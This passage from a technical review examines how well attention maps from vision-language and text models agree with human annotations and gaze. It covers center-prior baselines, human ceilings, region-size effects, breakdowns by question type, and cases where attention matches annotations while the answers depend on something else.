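The reversal is real, but the test penalizes maps that concentrate on the center of the image. It keeps only human maps with zero or negative correlation with the center map, so the center map can't score above zero, and a map that resembles it will probably do badly too. The saliency model's negative score therefore isn't good evidence that its maps contain nothing useful about the image. The attention maps also did poorly, with the best reaching only 0.114.

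### Early results on text

Sen and colleagues measured agreement on restaurant reviews of three lengths. They used two recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. One worked from left to right only, while the other also processed the review from right to left. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three annotators or, in the first row, over the three pairs of annotators:

| | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
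|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.740 | 0.727 | 0.700 |
| Attention, both directions | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.610 |
| Attention, one direction | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.600 |
| Share of ceiling, both directions | 81% | 68% | 55% |

Agreement fell with length even after adjusting for the lower human ceiling. Dividing the model's score by the human score would have given 94, 90 and 87 percent, hiding most of the decline.

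The human scores are also lower than they might be, because people marked each word as either relevant or not. If two people each mark 12 words out of 50 and have seven in common, they reach an AUROC of only 0.73, since all the words the first person left unmarked are tied. Attention weights rank every word, which gives the model an advantage.

On the 50-word reviews, the two networks classified sentiment with similar accuracy (93 and 91 percent) but differed greatly in how well their attention agreed with people. In negative reviews, the one-direction network's attention picked out more than twice as many positive words as negative ones, whereas people picked one positive word for every five negative ones. Sen and colleagues point out that a network that reads in both directions has the context on either side of each word, as a human reader does. Another reason is probably that in a one-direction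 network, the vectors at the last few words can summarize the whole review, so the network can classify it correctly while putting most of its attention on words that are uninformative by themselves.

Sen and colleagues did not test a word-class heuristic for AUROC, but their figures for the 50-word reviews allow a rough estimate of its score. Among the words that all three annotators marked, 26 percent were adjectives, 14 percent adverbs and 43 percent nouns. In the reviews as a whole, the shares were about 7, 9 and 34 percent (after rescaling, because the published shares add up to only 32 percent). Ranking adjectives first, then adverbs, then nouns, with all other words tied last, would give an AUROC of about 0.73 against the unanimous marks. This estimate slightly favors the heuristic, because the ranking comes from the same data, but it is still close to the 0.79 that attention achieved.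 Much of attention's score may therefore reflect parts of speech.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a heuristic that beat attention. Their network classified whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second. The heuristic scored each word by adding up its similarity to the content words in the other sentence, using standard word vectors, and ignored function words such as "the". For "Two men on bicycles competing in a race" and "People are riding bikes", it would favor words such as "bicycles" and "men". On pairs where the first sentence did imply the second, the heuristic's ROC curve against human highlights was clearly better than that of the network's attention.

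The result is more striking because the annotation instructions worked against the heuristic. Annotators were told to focus on the less obvious words and not on words that both sentences repeated, which are exactly the words that score highest on similarity. But ignoring function words might have been enough for the heuristic to beat attention, because verbs, nouns and adjectives made up 73 percent of the highlighted words in the test set, and much of the attention weight fell on articles and punctuation.

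The heuristic's overall correlation with the human highlights was only about 0.52, and it varied a lot between sentences. Nguyen and colleagues studied one fairly small recurrent network and had no human ceiling, so their study doesn't show that the heuristic would also beat attention in current models. Still, their result shows that a paper reporting agreement on text should include a heuristic like this, which takes a few lines of code.

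### Eye movements and the center of the image

The most thorough recent test of baselines is an eye-movement study by Christian and colleagues at Princeton, using photos that each contained at least one person. In it, 27 people said what someone in the photo was paying attention to (the Social task), and 22 people described the whole scene (the Describe task). The researchers tested four captioning models of their own and two large pretrained vision-language models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. For each pretrained model, they used the single attention head that best matched people's eye movements on other images.

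The table gives some of their results as percentages of the pairwise human ceiling, before and after removing the effect of the center prior:

| Map | Social | Social, center removed | Describe | Describe, center removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center prior | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Outlines of all people | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |
| GBVS saliency model | 76 | 20 | 92 | 21 |
| Best captioning model | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
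| Weakest captioning model | 57 | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |

In the Describe task, the center prior did better than all four captioning models and as well as Molmo. In the Social task, a map that highlighted every person in the photo beat all the models, although it didn't depend on which person the participant had chosen.

To remove the effect of the center, Christian and colleagues used a partial correlation. This measures how closely two maps, x and y, still match after accounting for their similarity to a third map, z:

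$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

For the best captioning model in the Describe task, the correlation with gaze was 0.222. The model's maps had a correlation of 0.55 with the center prior, and gaze had a correlation of 0.233 with it. Controlling for the center prior gives a partial correlation of (0.222 − 0.128)/0.812, or about 0.12, close to the 0.109 that Christian and colleagues got by applying the formula image by image. So about half of this model's apparent agreement with gaze came from a shared center bias. This method is fairer than deleting central images, because it keeps all the data and doesn't force central maps below zero. The researchers recomputed the human ceiling in the same way, since people share the center bias too.

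Comparing a model's raw score with the baseline's isn't enough to show whether its attention merely follows the center prior. In the Describe task, Molmo and the center prior had nearly the same raw score (0.234 and 0.233), but Molmo still reached 89 percent of the ceiling after the correction, so its attention must have matched people's gaze largely for reasons other than a central bias. GBVS had a similar raw score but lost nearly all of it after the correction, because its maps were almost identical to the center prior.

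Qwen3.5 did much worse than Molmo, though both are large, recent models. Its attention maps had only 8 by 8 cells in this study, compared with Molmo's 28 by 28, which may explain some of the gap. The saliency models' maps and the person outlines were blurred by whatever amount suited them best, while the model maps in the table were not blurred. Blurring the captioning models' maps raised their scores by 3.5 to 14.4 points, but the best still fell just short of the center prior in the Describe task and the person outlines in the Social task.

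The study also includes a version of the other-question baseline, because both groups looked at the same photos. People's average gaze maps for the two tasks had a correlation of 0.66. The correlation between tasks was 0.75 and 0.77 for the two captioning models that agreed best with people, and about 0.35 for the other two. The best-scoring maps changed less between tasks than human gaze did. This is worrying for anyone who wants a heatmap to show what the model used for a particular question, because ranking maps by agreement can favor the one that responds least to the question.

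### Current models on older annotations

Two studies have compared recent vision-language models with the VQA-HAT deblurring maps and reached opposite conclusions. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) found rank correlations of −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision, and an IoU of about 0.01 for both. It concluded that the regions these models focus on can differ significantly from those people choose.

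Xing and colleagues made their maps by searching for a mask for each answer, rather than from attention weights. They looked for pixels that lowered the probability of the answer's most image-dependent tokens when blurred, and restored it when revealed in a blurred image. The search penalized large masks. The maps are meant to show which pixels the model relies on, and the paper says that a model's focus needn't match people's, so low agreement isn't necessarily a fault in the maps.

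Shen argues that the negative correlations may be an artifact of the search, which rewards small, scattered masks, while people sharpen whole objects. That would explain the tiny IoU. It explains the rank correlation less fully, because a mask that is nearly uniform apart from a few specks should score close to zero, not −0.2.

Shen tested raw attention and several other ways of making a map from Qwen2.5-VL. The reference for each question was the average of deblurring maps from at least three people.

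| Method | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, all layers | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| TMME, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |

Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in some part of the network would change the output. TMME and Shen's own method, GLIMPSE, multiply each attention weight by its gradient and keep only the positive products, so a weight counts only if raising it would make the answer's next token more likely. GLIMPSE also gives more influence to later layers, to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are large, and to the tokens the model produced with the most confidence.

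GLIMPSE's lead over raw attention probably comes more from its extra weight on later layers than from its gradients. When Shen removed that weight, the rank correlation fell from 0.250 to −0.167, whereas averaging the heads equally lowered it only to 0.234. TMME's correlation likewise went from negative to positive when Shen restricted it to the last 12 layers. The raw-attention map averaged every layer, including the early ones that usually match evidence poorly, and Shen didn't test raw attention from the later layers alone. A few well-chosen heads might have closed much of the gap with GLIMPSE.

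Shen also reports no center prior and no human ceiling. On the full VQA-HAT validation set, Das and colleagues' center map had a rank correlation of 0.458 with human maps, far above GLIMPSE's 0.250. Shen used only open-ended questions and averaged several people's maps, so the center map's score would be somewhat different on that data, but it would be surprising if it fell by half. GLIMPSE is clearly better than the methods Shen compared it with, but this experiment doesn't show that it agrees with human maps better than a fixed center map does.

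Researchers can also get a saliency map from a model without access to its attention weights. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), they prompted GPT-4o, Claude and two Gemini models and built maps from the results for 33 images. The best maps, from Gemini Pro, had an AUROC of 0.84 against people's average gaze. This score is high relative to chance, but it measures how well a model can predict important locations when prompted to do so. The attention weights behind an ordinary answer might look quite different.

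### Medical images

Medical images are a harder test, and results on them look contradictory at first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, worked with three doctors to build a dataset of about 28,000 questions, each with a box around the organ or lesion it concerns. They designed the questions so that a model would need little medical knowledge to work out where to look. For comparison, they generated questions the same way for an equal number of everyday photos.

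Liu and colleagues tested eight medical vision-language models, averaging the heads in each layer and correcting the maps with a generic prompt. Their measures included the attention ratio, which is the average attention inside the box divided by the average over the whole image, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is lower when attention is spread over the box more as it would be in an ideal map. On both measures, all eight models matched the boxes less well on medical images than on everyday photos, in most layers and for both types of question in the dataset. LLaVA-1.5, a general model, had the same problem with medical images. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the medical domain rather than from these particular models.

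Differences in box size are unlikely to fully explain why Liu and colleagues found lower attention ratios and higher KL divergences for medical images than for everyday ones. Larger medical boxes could lower the ratio, which can reach 10 when a box covers a tenth of the image but only 2 when it covers half. But they would normally lower the divergence too, because even uniform attention puts more of its weight inside a larger box. Location is harder to rule out. If the everyday objects were more central than the organs and lesions, a model with a center bias would produce the same pattern. Comparison with a center prior for each set of images would have been a useful check.

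The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports high hit rates for a model that drafts radiology reports. A hit means that the region the model attended to falls within the box that marks the finding.

| Dataset | Hit rate | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FracAtlas (fractures) | 78.7% | 90.2% |
| MS-CXR (chest X-rays) | 90.2% | 61.2% |

Mall and colleagues argue that overlap measures such as IoU are wrong for attention, because a model can attend to the correct area without tracing a lesion's outline. This is reasonable for a tool that only has to direct a radiologist to the right area. But the hit rate doesn't measure precision, and a large box is easy to hit. Mall and colleagues describe five ways of making a map, including Grad-CAM, rollout and attention weights, but don't specify which one produced these hit rates.

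They also take the chest result as evidence of genuine visual grounding, since the model usually attended to the right place even when its answer was wrong. But a fixed map of where findings usually are might also hit often, whether or not the model's answer was right, because chest X-rays all have roughly the same layout and many findings are in the lungs or the heart. Mall and colleagues report no such baseline.

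Accounting for a baseline could reverse the order of the two datasets. Suppose a fixed map hit 70 percent of the chest boxes and 10 percent of the fracture boxes, which are usually smaller and could be anywhere along a bone. The model would then have closed 67 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on chests, and 76 percent on fractures.

The two studies don't really conflict. Liu and colleagues measured how average attention is spread over the whole image, compared with everyday photos, while Mall and colleagues checked whether one region was in the right place. A model with diffuse attention and a single peak on the lesion would score badly on the first measure and well on the second.

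### Comparing published scores

| Study | Map | Measure | Score | Strongest baseline | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Attention, whole question | Rank correlation | 0.264 | 0.497 | 0.623 |
| Sen and colleagues | Attention, 50-word reviews | AUROC | 0.69 | 0.5 (chance) | 0.74 |
| Christian and colleagues | Molmo attention, Describe task | Rank correlation | 0.234 | 0.233 | 0.248 |
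| Xing and colleagues | Optimized mask | Rank correlation | −0.20 | none | none |
| Shen | GLIMPSE | Rank correlation | 0.250 | none | none |
| Mall and colleagues | Heatmap, chest X-rays | Hit rate | 90.2% | none | none |

These studies shouldn't be ranked by score, because even scores on the same measure can mean very different things. Das and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.264 was 42 percent of the human ceiling, while Christian and colleagues' 0.234 was 94 percent of theirs, mainly because one person's gaze is a much noisier reference than a deblurring map. Converting the scores to shares of the ceiling would help only a little, since ceilings depend on how many people contribute to each reference map and whether their marks are graded. The studies also chose heads and layers differently, and some of the maps aren't attention weights.

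In all three studies that tested a simple baseline against attention (Das, Nguyen and Christian, with their colleagues), a map that required no question-answering or captioning model matched or beat most of the attention maps. The method of extracting a map can also matter as much as the model. Shen's scores for a single model ranged from −0.153 to 0.250 depending on the method. Closer agreement with people doesn't reliably accompany more accurate answers. Sen and colleagues' two networks were almost equally accurate but agreed with people to very different degrees, and Harrison.Rad 1.5 had its higher hit rate on the dataset where it answered less accurately.

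Both image studies that corrected for the center found some remaining agreement: 0.04 to 0.11 in the 2016 models, and most of the human ceiling for Molmo. Attention can therefore follow the content of a particular image, at least in some models and heads. The extent has to be measured for each model and dataset, and a raw agreement score is a poor guide to it.

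## Why agreement differs between question types

Average agreement across all questions can hide large differences between question types. A model's attention may match people's marks closely for "What color is the car?" and poorly for "How many cars are there?", even on the same photo. This gap may arise because the model finds the evidence for colors but not for counts, though region size, question wording and disagreement among annotators can also produce it.

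### Splitting the score

The researcher assigns each question to a type, computes its AUROC as before, and averages the scores within each type. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) use four types for questions about photos in *On the Cognition of Visual Question Answering Models and Human Intelligence*: questions about objects ("What color is the umbrella?"), about the scene ("Is it raining?"), about numbers, and those that require outside knowledge ("Is this a vegetarian pizza?"). It is best to fix the types before looking at any scores, as with the choice of measure.

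Dividing the questions into more types also leaves fewer in each. In the earlier example, 400 images gave an interval of about ±0.02. If those images were divided evenly among eight types, the interval would be about ±0.055 for each type and ±0.08 for the difference between two types.

The way a researcher makes an attention map can favor one type of question. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) altered the internal vectors of ten vision-language models as they answered multiple-choice questions about colors and positions. The effect on color answers peaked four to eight layers earlier than the effect on position answers. The experiment didn't measure attention weights, but it suggests that a map from one fixed layer may suit some questions better than others.

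The form of a question also affects attention. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reports that constrained framings, such as a yes/no version of an open question, moved attention away from the target region and spread it more widely. Rewording the question changed attention about three times as much as rewording the instructions around it. If every presence question in a dataset is yes/no and every color question is open, a gap in agreement between them may be due to the format. Asking some of the color questions in yes/no form, such as "Is the car red?", would help separate the effect of format from the effect of what the question is about.

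### The size and place of the region

Some question types are mostly about objects in the middle of the picture, so a center prior, a baseline that always gives the middle the most weight, can score well on them. Suppose attention scores 0.90 on color questions and 0.75 on position questions, while the center prior scores 0.85 and 0.55. Attention beats the prior by 0.05 on color and by 0.20 on position, so the evidence that attention follows the image is stronger for position questions, even though their score is lower. The center prior should therefore be scored separately for each question type.

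An attention map with one tight peak tends to get a higher AUROC when the relevant region is small, although a random map scores 0.5 at any size. Suppose an image has 256 tokens, and attention peaks on the right object and is random everywhere else. If the object is a cup that covers four tokens and the peak covers all four, the AUROC is 1. If the object is a bus that covers 100 tokens and the peak covers 20 of them, the other 80 are no better than random, and the AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. The peak is on the right object in both cases, but questions about cups will appear to have much better maps.

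Models are worse at answering questions about small details, even though Zhang and colleagues found that they can often locate those details. Attention can therefore agree well with human annotations on question types where the relevant regions are small, even when the model's answers are poor.

Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) depends even more on size. If a region covers a share p of the image, the highest NSS that any map can reach is

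$$\text{NSS}_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The highest possible NSS is about 10 for a region that covers 1 percent of the image, 4.9 for 4 percent and 1.7 for 25 percent. Comparing NSS between question types without reporting the size of the annotated regions is therefore risky.

Agreement is also easier to reach when the evidence is compact. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, GPT-4o's map agreed best with people's gaze (AUROC 0.92) on a photo where the hazard occupied a well-defined area, and agreement was weaker where gaze was spread out. These maps aren't attention weights, but spread-out gaze is harder to match with any map.

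### An early breakdown by reasoning step

*AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) split each question into steps rather than only sorting questions by type. "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?" requires finding the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. Each step is one of eight operations, and existing annotations of the photo provide the boxes relevant to it. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 20 people answering 1,422 questions about 987 photos, with three seconds to look at each photo. They compared the eye movements with attention from question-answering models of the time. Some versions of the models spread attention over a grid, and others over boxes from an object detector.

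The figures below come from the extended study, *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). The attention columns use a version of NSS, so a score of zero means chance-level agreement. The answer columns give the share of people who answered correctly and the score the object-based model assigned to the correct answer.

| Operation | People's attention | Object-based attention | Grid attention | People's answers | Model's answers |
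|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select: find a kind of object | 2.91 | 1.59 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Filter: keep those with an attribute | 2.81 | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Relate: connect two objects | 3.52 | 2.24 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Query: read off an attribute | 3.95 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Verify: check an attribute | 3.63 | 2.09 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Compare: compare an attribute | 2.67 | 1.20 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
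| And: require both results | 2.20 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Or: require either result | 2.43 | 1.86 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The object-based model's attention was most accurate on the query operation, where its answers were least accurate. For a question such as "What color is the table the vase is below?", attention often found the table, but the model still gave the wrong color. Chen and colleagues attribute this to weak recognition. The question format probably contributed too, because a color question has many more possible answers than a yes/no question. On "or" questions, the model scored higher than people did even though its attention was less accurate than theirs, possibly because some of those answers were easy to guess.

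The ranking of the operations is less reliable than it looks in the table. For "or", the researchers took the score of the best-matching box, while for "and" they averaged over the groups of boxes. If two objects score 4 and 1, the same map gets 4 on "or" and 2.5 on "and". The boxes may also differ in size. All the objects relevant to a question cover at most 4 percent of the photo, but under the formula above, the maximum scores can still differ greatly.

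Agreement also depends on where a step falls in the reasoning chain. Both people's and models' attention matched the boxes best at the third or fourth step. Select usually comes early in the chain and query at the end, so part of query's high score may come from being close to the answer. People who answered correctly tended to look at the early objects first, then the later ones. Models that computed several attention maps per question mostly attended to the later objects from the start. Such a model would lose credit for missing the jeans if a single annotation covered everything relevant, but would get full credit if it covered only the bag.

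People with higher attention scores tended to answer more accurately. On query steps, those who answered correctly scored 4.17 and those who answered wrongly scored 2.03. For the object-based model, the correlation between attention scores and correct answers was 0.33 on query steps but about zero on select and filter steps. For grid attention, it was −0.17 on relate steps. How well agreement predicts a correct answer therefore depends on both the type of question and the type of attention.

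### Questions that name the object

The question "What color is the car?" names the object the model needs to find. A program that can detect cars but not colors would highlight the car and get an AUROC close to 1. For this kind of question, a high score shows that attention matched a word to a region, but answering also requires identifying the property the question asks about.

A harder test is whether attention shifts when the question about an image changes. Even people's attention shifts less than one might expect. Among 299 photos with at least two questions, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between gaze maps for different questions about the same photo. The correlation was 0.68 in the first second of viewing and 0.44 in the third, as people turned from getting an overview to finding what the question was about.

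Zhao, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *QCAP-VQA*, have a measure for this called question conditioning. Let a₁ and a₂ be the attention maps for two questions about one image, and R₁ and R₂ the regions the questions name. Then

$$\text{QC}=100\,(a_1-a_2)\cdot(R_1-R_2)$$

where the dot means multiplying patch by patch and adding up the results. Suppose one question is about the liver and the other is about the spleen, with these invented shares of attention:

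| | On the liver | On the spleen |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the liver | 30% | 10% |
| Question about the spleen | 20% | 15% |

Attention on the liver is 10 points higher for the liver question than for the spleen question, and attention on the spleen is 5 points lower, so the score is 15. The score is positive even though the liver gets more attention than the spleen for both questions, because it measures only how attention changes between them. An attention map that was the same for both questions would score zero, however well it matched one of the organs.

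Large organs tend to receive more of any shift in attention, so a second version of the score divides the change in each region by the region's area. If the liver covers 40 patches and the spleen covers 10, the adjusted score is 10/40 + 5/10 = 0.75. The two versions can have opposite signs. If only 6 percent of attention had gone to the spleen on the spleen question, the raw score would be 10 − 4 = 6, but the adjusted score would be 10/40 − 4/10 = −0.15.

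Zhao and colleagues applied both versions to a small model that answers questions about medical scans. During training, they rewarded some of its eight image-reading heads for attending to regions that a segmentation program had proposed for each question. The reward stopped once a head put 40 percent of its attention there. They then compared the attention with expert-drawn boxes that they had not used in training.

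| Heads rewarded | Answer accuracy | Attention on the named structure | QC | QC adjusted for area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.23% | 9.23% | +0.88 | −0.04 |
| Three | 84.26% | 10.89% | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| All eight | 84.29% | 12.90% | −1.67 | −0.44 |

The model with all eight heads rewarded put the most attention on the named structures, but when the question about a scan changed, its attention tended to move the wrong way. The proposed regions were often wrong, and the model learned these errors. In one scan, 64 percent of the region proposed for a spleen question lay on the liver and 1.2 percent on the spleen. When asked about the spleen, the model put 85 percent of its attention on the liver. Its answers were as accurate overall as those of the other two models, so the misplaced attention could not be detected from overall accuracy.

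The question-conditioning scores come from only 15 pairs of questions on 13 images, so the evidence is limited. But after adjusting for area, no model had a clearly positive score, including the one without the reward. These attention maps do not seem to match even a named organ to its location.

A model that reads electrocardiograms did much better. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels called leads. Damage to the lower wall shows mainly in three of them, and damage to the front wall in four others. In *LEAP-LLM*, Agarwal, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept the recording the same and changed the question from the lower wall to the front wall. The share of attention on the lower-wall leads fell from 79.8 to 9.1 percent, while that on the front-wall leads rose from 7.7 to 78.4 percent. Together, these changes would give a question-conditioning score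 of 141 out of 200.

However, attention could move this way without the model using the heartbeat. The question names the wall, the model labels each lead, and a module selects signals according to the question, so a fixed table linking each wall to its leads would have the same effect. The more convincing evidence is that replacing the matching leads made the correct answer much less likely, while replacing the other group had little effect.

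### Matching a sound without finding the moment

An audio study shows how to compare two types of question on the same region. Shin (2026), in *Heard But Not Said*, attached two descriptions to the same few seconds of a music track. One described a state ("only piano and bass are playing") and the other a change ("the guitar drops out, leaving piano and bass"). Because the seconds are the same, neither the region's length nor its place in the track can explain a difference between the two descriptions.

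Shin averaged attention from the last token of the prompt over all heads in the last third of the layers. The measure was how much more attention fell inside the described seconds than outside, minus the same difference for another description of the same track. Only two models showed a clear excess:

| | State | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.044 | 0.062 |

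These effects are tiny, since they are measured in standard deviations. For two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a gap of 0.062 gives an AUROC of about 0.52. Neither type had a consistent advantage. When Shin used the attention peaks to predict where the described moment was, both models did worse than always guessing the most common position.

Shin then cut each track into two-second pieces and shuffled them. Attention followed the matching sound to its new position, so it didn't depend only on position in the track. But shuffling also breaks up the order of events. A piece with only piano and bass still draws attention, even though it may no longer come after the guitar stops. Shin concludes that attention was matching sounds locally. Local matching would be enough to find a state, but a description of a change also includes the state that follows it, so highlighting the right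 seconds doesn't show that the model noticed the change.

In another test, the models could sometimes detect changes. Shin played them short windows of the track and compared how strongly they leaned toward "yes" for each. Given only a two-second window, Qwen3-Omni located 11.8 percent of the changes, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. When the preceding eight seconds were included, it located 26.8 percent. The model therefore had an ability that was not visible in its attention map of the full track.

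### Answers that don't need the image

A model can attend to the right object and still take its answer from the question. Suppose that a researcher measures agreement on equal numbers of color and counting questions, then hides the annotated region and asks again. The numbers here are invented, and hiding an equal area elsewhere is assumed to change almost no answers:

| | AUROC | Answers that change after hiding the region |
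|---|---|---|
| Color questions | 0.90 | 10% |
| Counting questions | 0.65 | 60% |
| Average | 0.775 | 35% |

The map looks excellent on the type of question where hiding the region people marked rarely changes the answer, and mediocre on the type where hiding it often does. Averaging the two types obscures this difference and suggests a fairly good map and a model that relies moderately on the marked regions. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If 90 percent were about color, the AUROC would rise to 0.875 and the share of changed answers would fall to 15 percent, with no change in the model.

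The color result makes sense if the model often predicts the color from the object's name. Given the question "What color is the banana?", such a model attends to the banana because the question names it, and answers "yellow" because bananas usually are. This attention produces a high AUROC, but hiding the banana doesn't change the answer because the answer never depended on the fruit's color in the image.

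The model may be using the image rather than guessing, since part of the banana may show outside the hidden area, or there may be a second one in the bowl. Asking the questions without any image would show how many answers the model can guess. Photos of green bananas would be another check, because a model that guesses should get the color wrong even when its attention is on the fruit.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found a similar split in real text models in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. Some tasks used a single text, such as classifying a film review from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative. Others used a pair of texts, such as answering a question about a short story from the bAbI dataset. The models were recurrent networks with one layer of attention. The researchers asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant. They then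 shuffled the weights randomly among the words and recorded how often the model was still right.

| | IMDB (single text) | bAbI (paired texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Top three words relevant | 84% | 98.5% |
| Correct answers, original weights | 91% | 98% |
| Correct answers, shuffled weights | 84% | 24% |

People found the words with the highest attention weights sensible in both tasks, but shuffling the weights lowered the score by 7 points on reviews and 74 on stories. Judging by agreement alone, attention would seem about equally informative in the two tasks.

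Vashishth and colleagues attribute this difference to how the networks compute the weights. In the paired tasks, a word's weight depends on the question as well as the word, so attention selects what is needed to answer the question. In single-text tasks there is no question, and they argue that the weights only control how much of each word's vector gets through. Repetition probably also contributes to the difference. A review usually expresses its opinion many times, so almost any mixture of its words is enough to identify it, while a story may contain the answer in one sentence.

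These results don't carry over directly to current models. Shuffling the weights in BERT, a transformer, substantially reduced accuracy on single texts too. Shuffling attention throughout a transformer disrupts far more than shuffling the weights in one final mixture of words, so it is a less specific test of whether the highlighted words mattered.

Yes/no questions are open to another kind of guessing. In *Localizing Before Answering*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can say "yes" to a question about opacity in the lung because the two words often appear together. They took questions about chest X-rays that a model had correctly answered "yes" and swapped the body part or the disease for another. On one set of X-rays, Gemini 1.5 changed its answer to "no" only 53 percent of the time for a new body part and 51 percent for a new disease. LLaVA-Med, which they had trained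 further on their own data, changed its answer 76 percent of the time in both cases. Some unchanged answers may be right, because the only stated rule for choosing a new pair is that it occurs somewhere in the data. Still, Gemini kept its "yes" about half the time, which is a good reason to measure guessing before interpreting a map.

Knowledge questions may draw less on the image. In *Seeing is Understanding* (2025), a modified model lets image tokens attend to the words of the prompt. Attention to nouns averaged 0.24 when the task was to check for an object, but at most 0.08 on exam-style knowledge questions. The paper attributes the difference to the model's use of prior knowledge. Longer prompts could also contribute, since they divide the same total attention among more words.

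Even when agreement is measured separately for each question type, we still need to test whether the model relies on the words it attends to within each type. On e-SNLI sentence pairs, *ICE* (2026) compared the overlap between attention and human highlights with a measure of faithfulness. The correlation was between 0.016 and 0.033 in three language models, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Questions without an agreed region

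For some questions, agreement is low mainly because the human annotations vary or are incomplete. When asked "Is it raining?", one person might mark the umbrellas, another the wet road and a third the sky, and all three are reasonable. For a comparison such as "Who is older?", someone might mark two faces, two whole people or only the older one. On counting questions, annotators also sometimes stop before finding every object, as in the deblurring study by Das and colleagues.

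Measuring how well people agree with each other on each question type helps show how much of the difference comes from the annotations. Suppose, in the invented example, that one person's marks predict another's with an AUROC of 0.95 on color questions and 0.70 on counting questions, while attention scores 0.90 and 0.65. If human agreement is the ceiling and scores are measured from the chance level of 0.5, attention reaches 89 percent of the ceiling on color questions (0.40/0.45) and 75 percent on counting questions (0.15/0.20), so much of the gap between its two scores comes from the annotations. If the ceiling for counting were 0.90, attention would reach only 38 percent of it, and the model would be the more likely problem.

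Mistakes by annotators lower the ceiling too. In *Tell Me Without Telling Me* (2025), people answered questions about charts by uncovering parts of a blurred image. Those who answered wrongly overlapped little in where they looked, although each looked at only a small area. Harder question types will have more wrong answers, so it is worth recording each annotator's answer and also computing the ceiling from only the annotators who answered correctly.

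Artificial images avoid the disagreement, because the researcher knows where every object is. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) used such images to measure how much the models' attention overlapped with the objects to be counted. Overlap hardly changed between images with fewer than 10 objects and images with more than 30, but it improved when the prompt described the objects' color or shape.

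Counting in ordinary photos may still be hard for the models. Xing and colleagues looked at examples of their optimized masks for several question types and found that all the models they compared had trouble locating the objects in counting questions. On some spatial and reasoning questions, the models focused on the right region but still answered wrongly. These examples are hand-picked and come without scores by question type, but they suggest that poor agreement on counting isn't always due to the annotators.

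Questions about absent objects are the hardest to score. When there was no such bottle for "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?", Chen and colleagues marked the 20 objects in the photo that most often appear alongside the missing object in other photos. This gives every question a score, but it assumes that those 20 objects are the right places to check.

It also makes a high score easy to get, because only the best-matching box counts for an operation such as select. If the scores of 20 boxes varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would average about 1.9, above the object-based model's 1.59 for select. Real boxes overlap and their scores vary less, so the highest score expected by chance is lower. Adding a red bottle to the photo and asking again would be a better test of whether the model had looked for one.

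## How attention can match the annotation while the answer rests on something else

Suppose a vision-language model has to count the legs in a picture of a five-legged dog. Its attention map highlights all five, as an annotator would, but the model answers "four". The map matches the human annotation almost perfectly, even though the answer seems to come from how many legs dogs usually have.

Attention can match the annotation even when the answer depends on something else, because an attention weight doesn't show what information the head takes from a position or what the rest of the model does with it.

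### The vectors behind the weights

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector before adding up the results, so a large weight on a small vector adds little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where α_ij is the attention weight on position j, x_j is the vector at that position, and f(x_j) is its value vector after the head's output matrix has converted it back to the model's full width. They propose measuring a position's contribution by the length of the whole product, not by the weight alone.

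In this invented example, the question is about the color of a car:

| | Weight | Length of vector | Length of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The heatmap would highlight the car, and an annotator would agree with it, but the sky contributes more than three times as much to the head's output.

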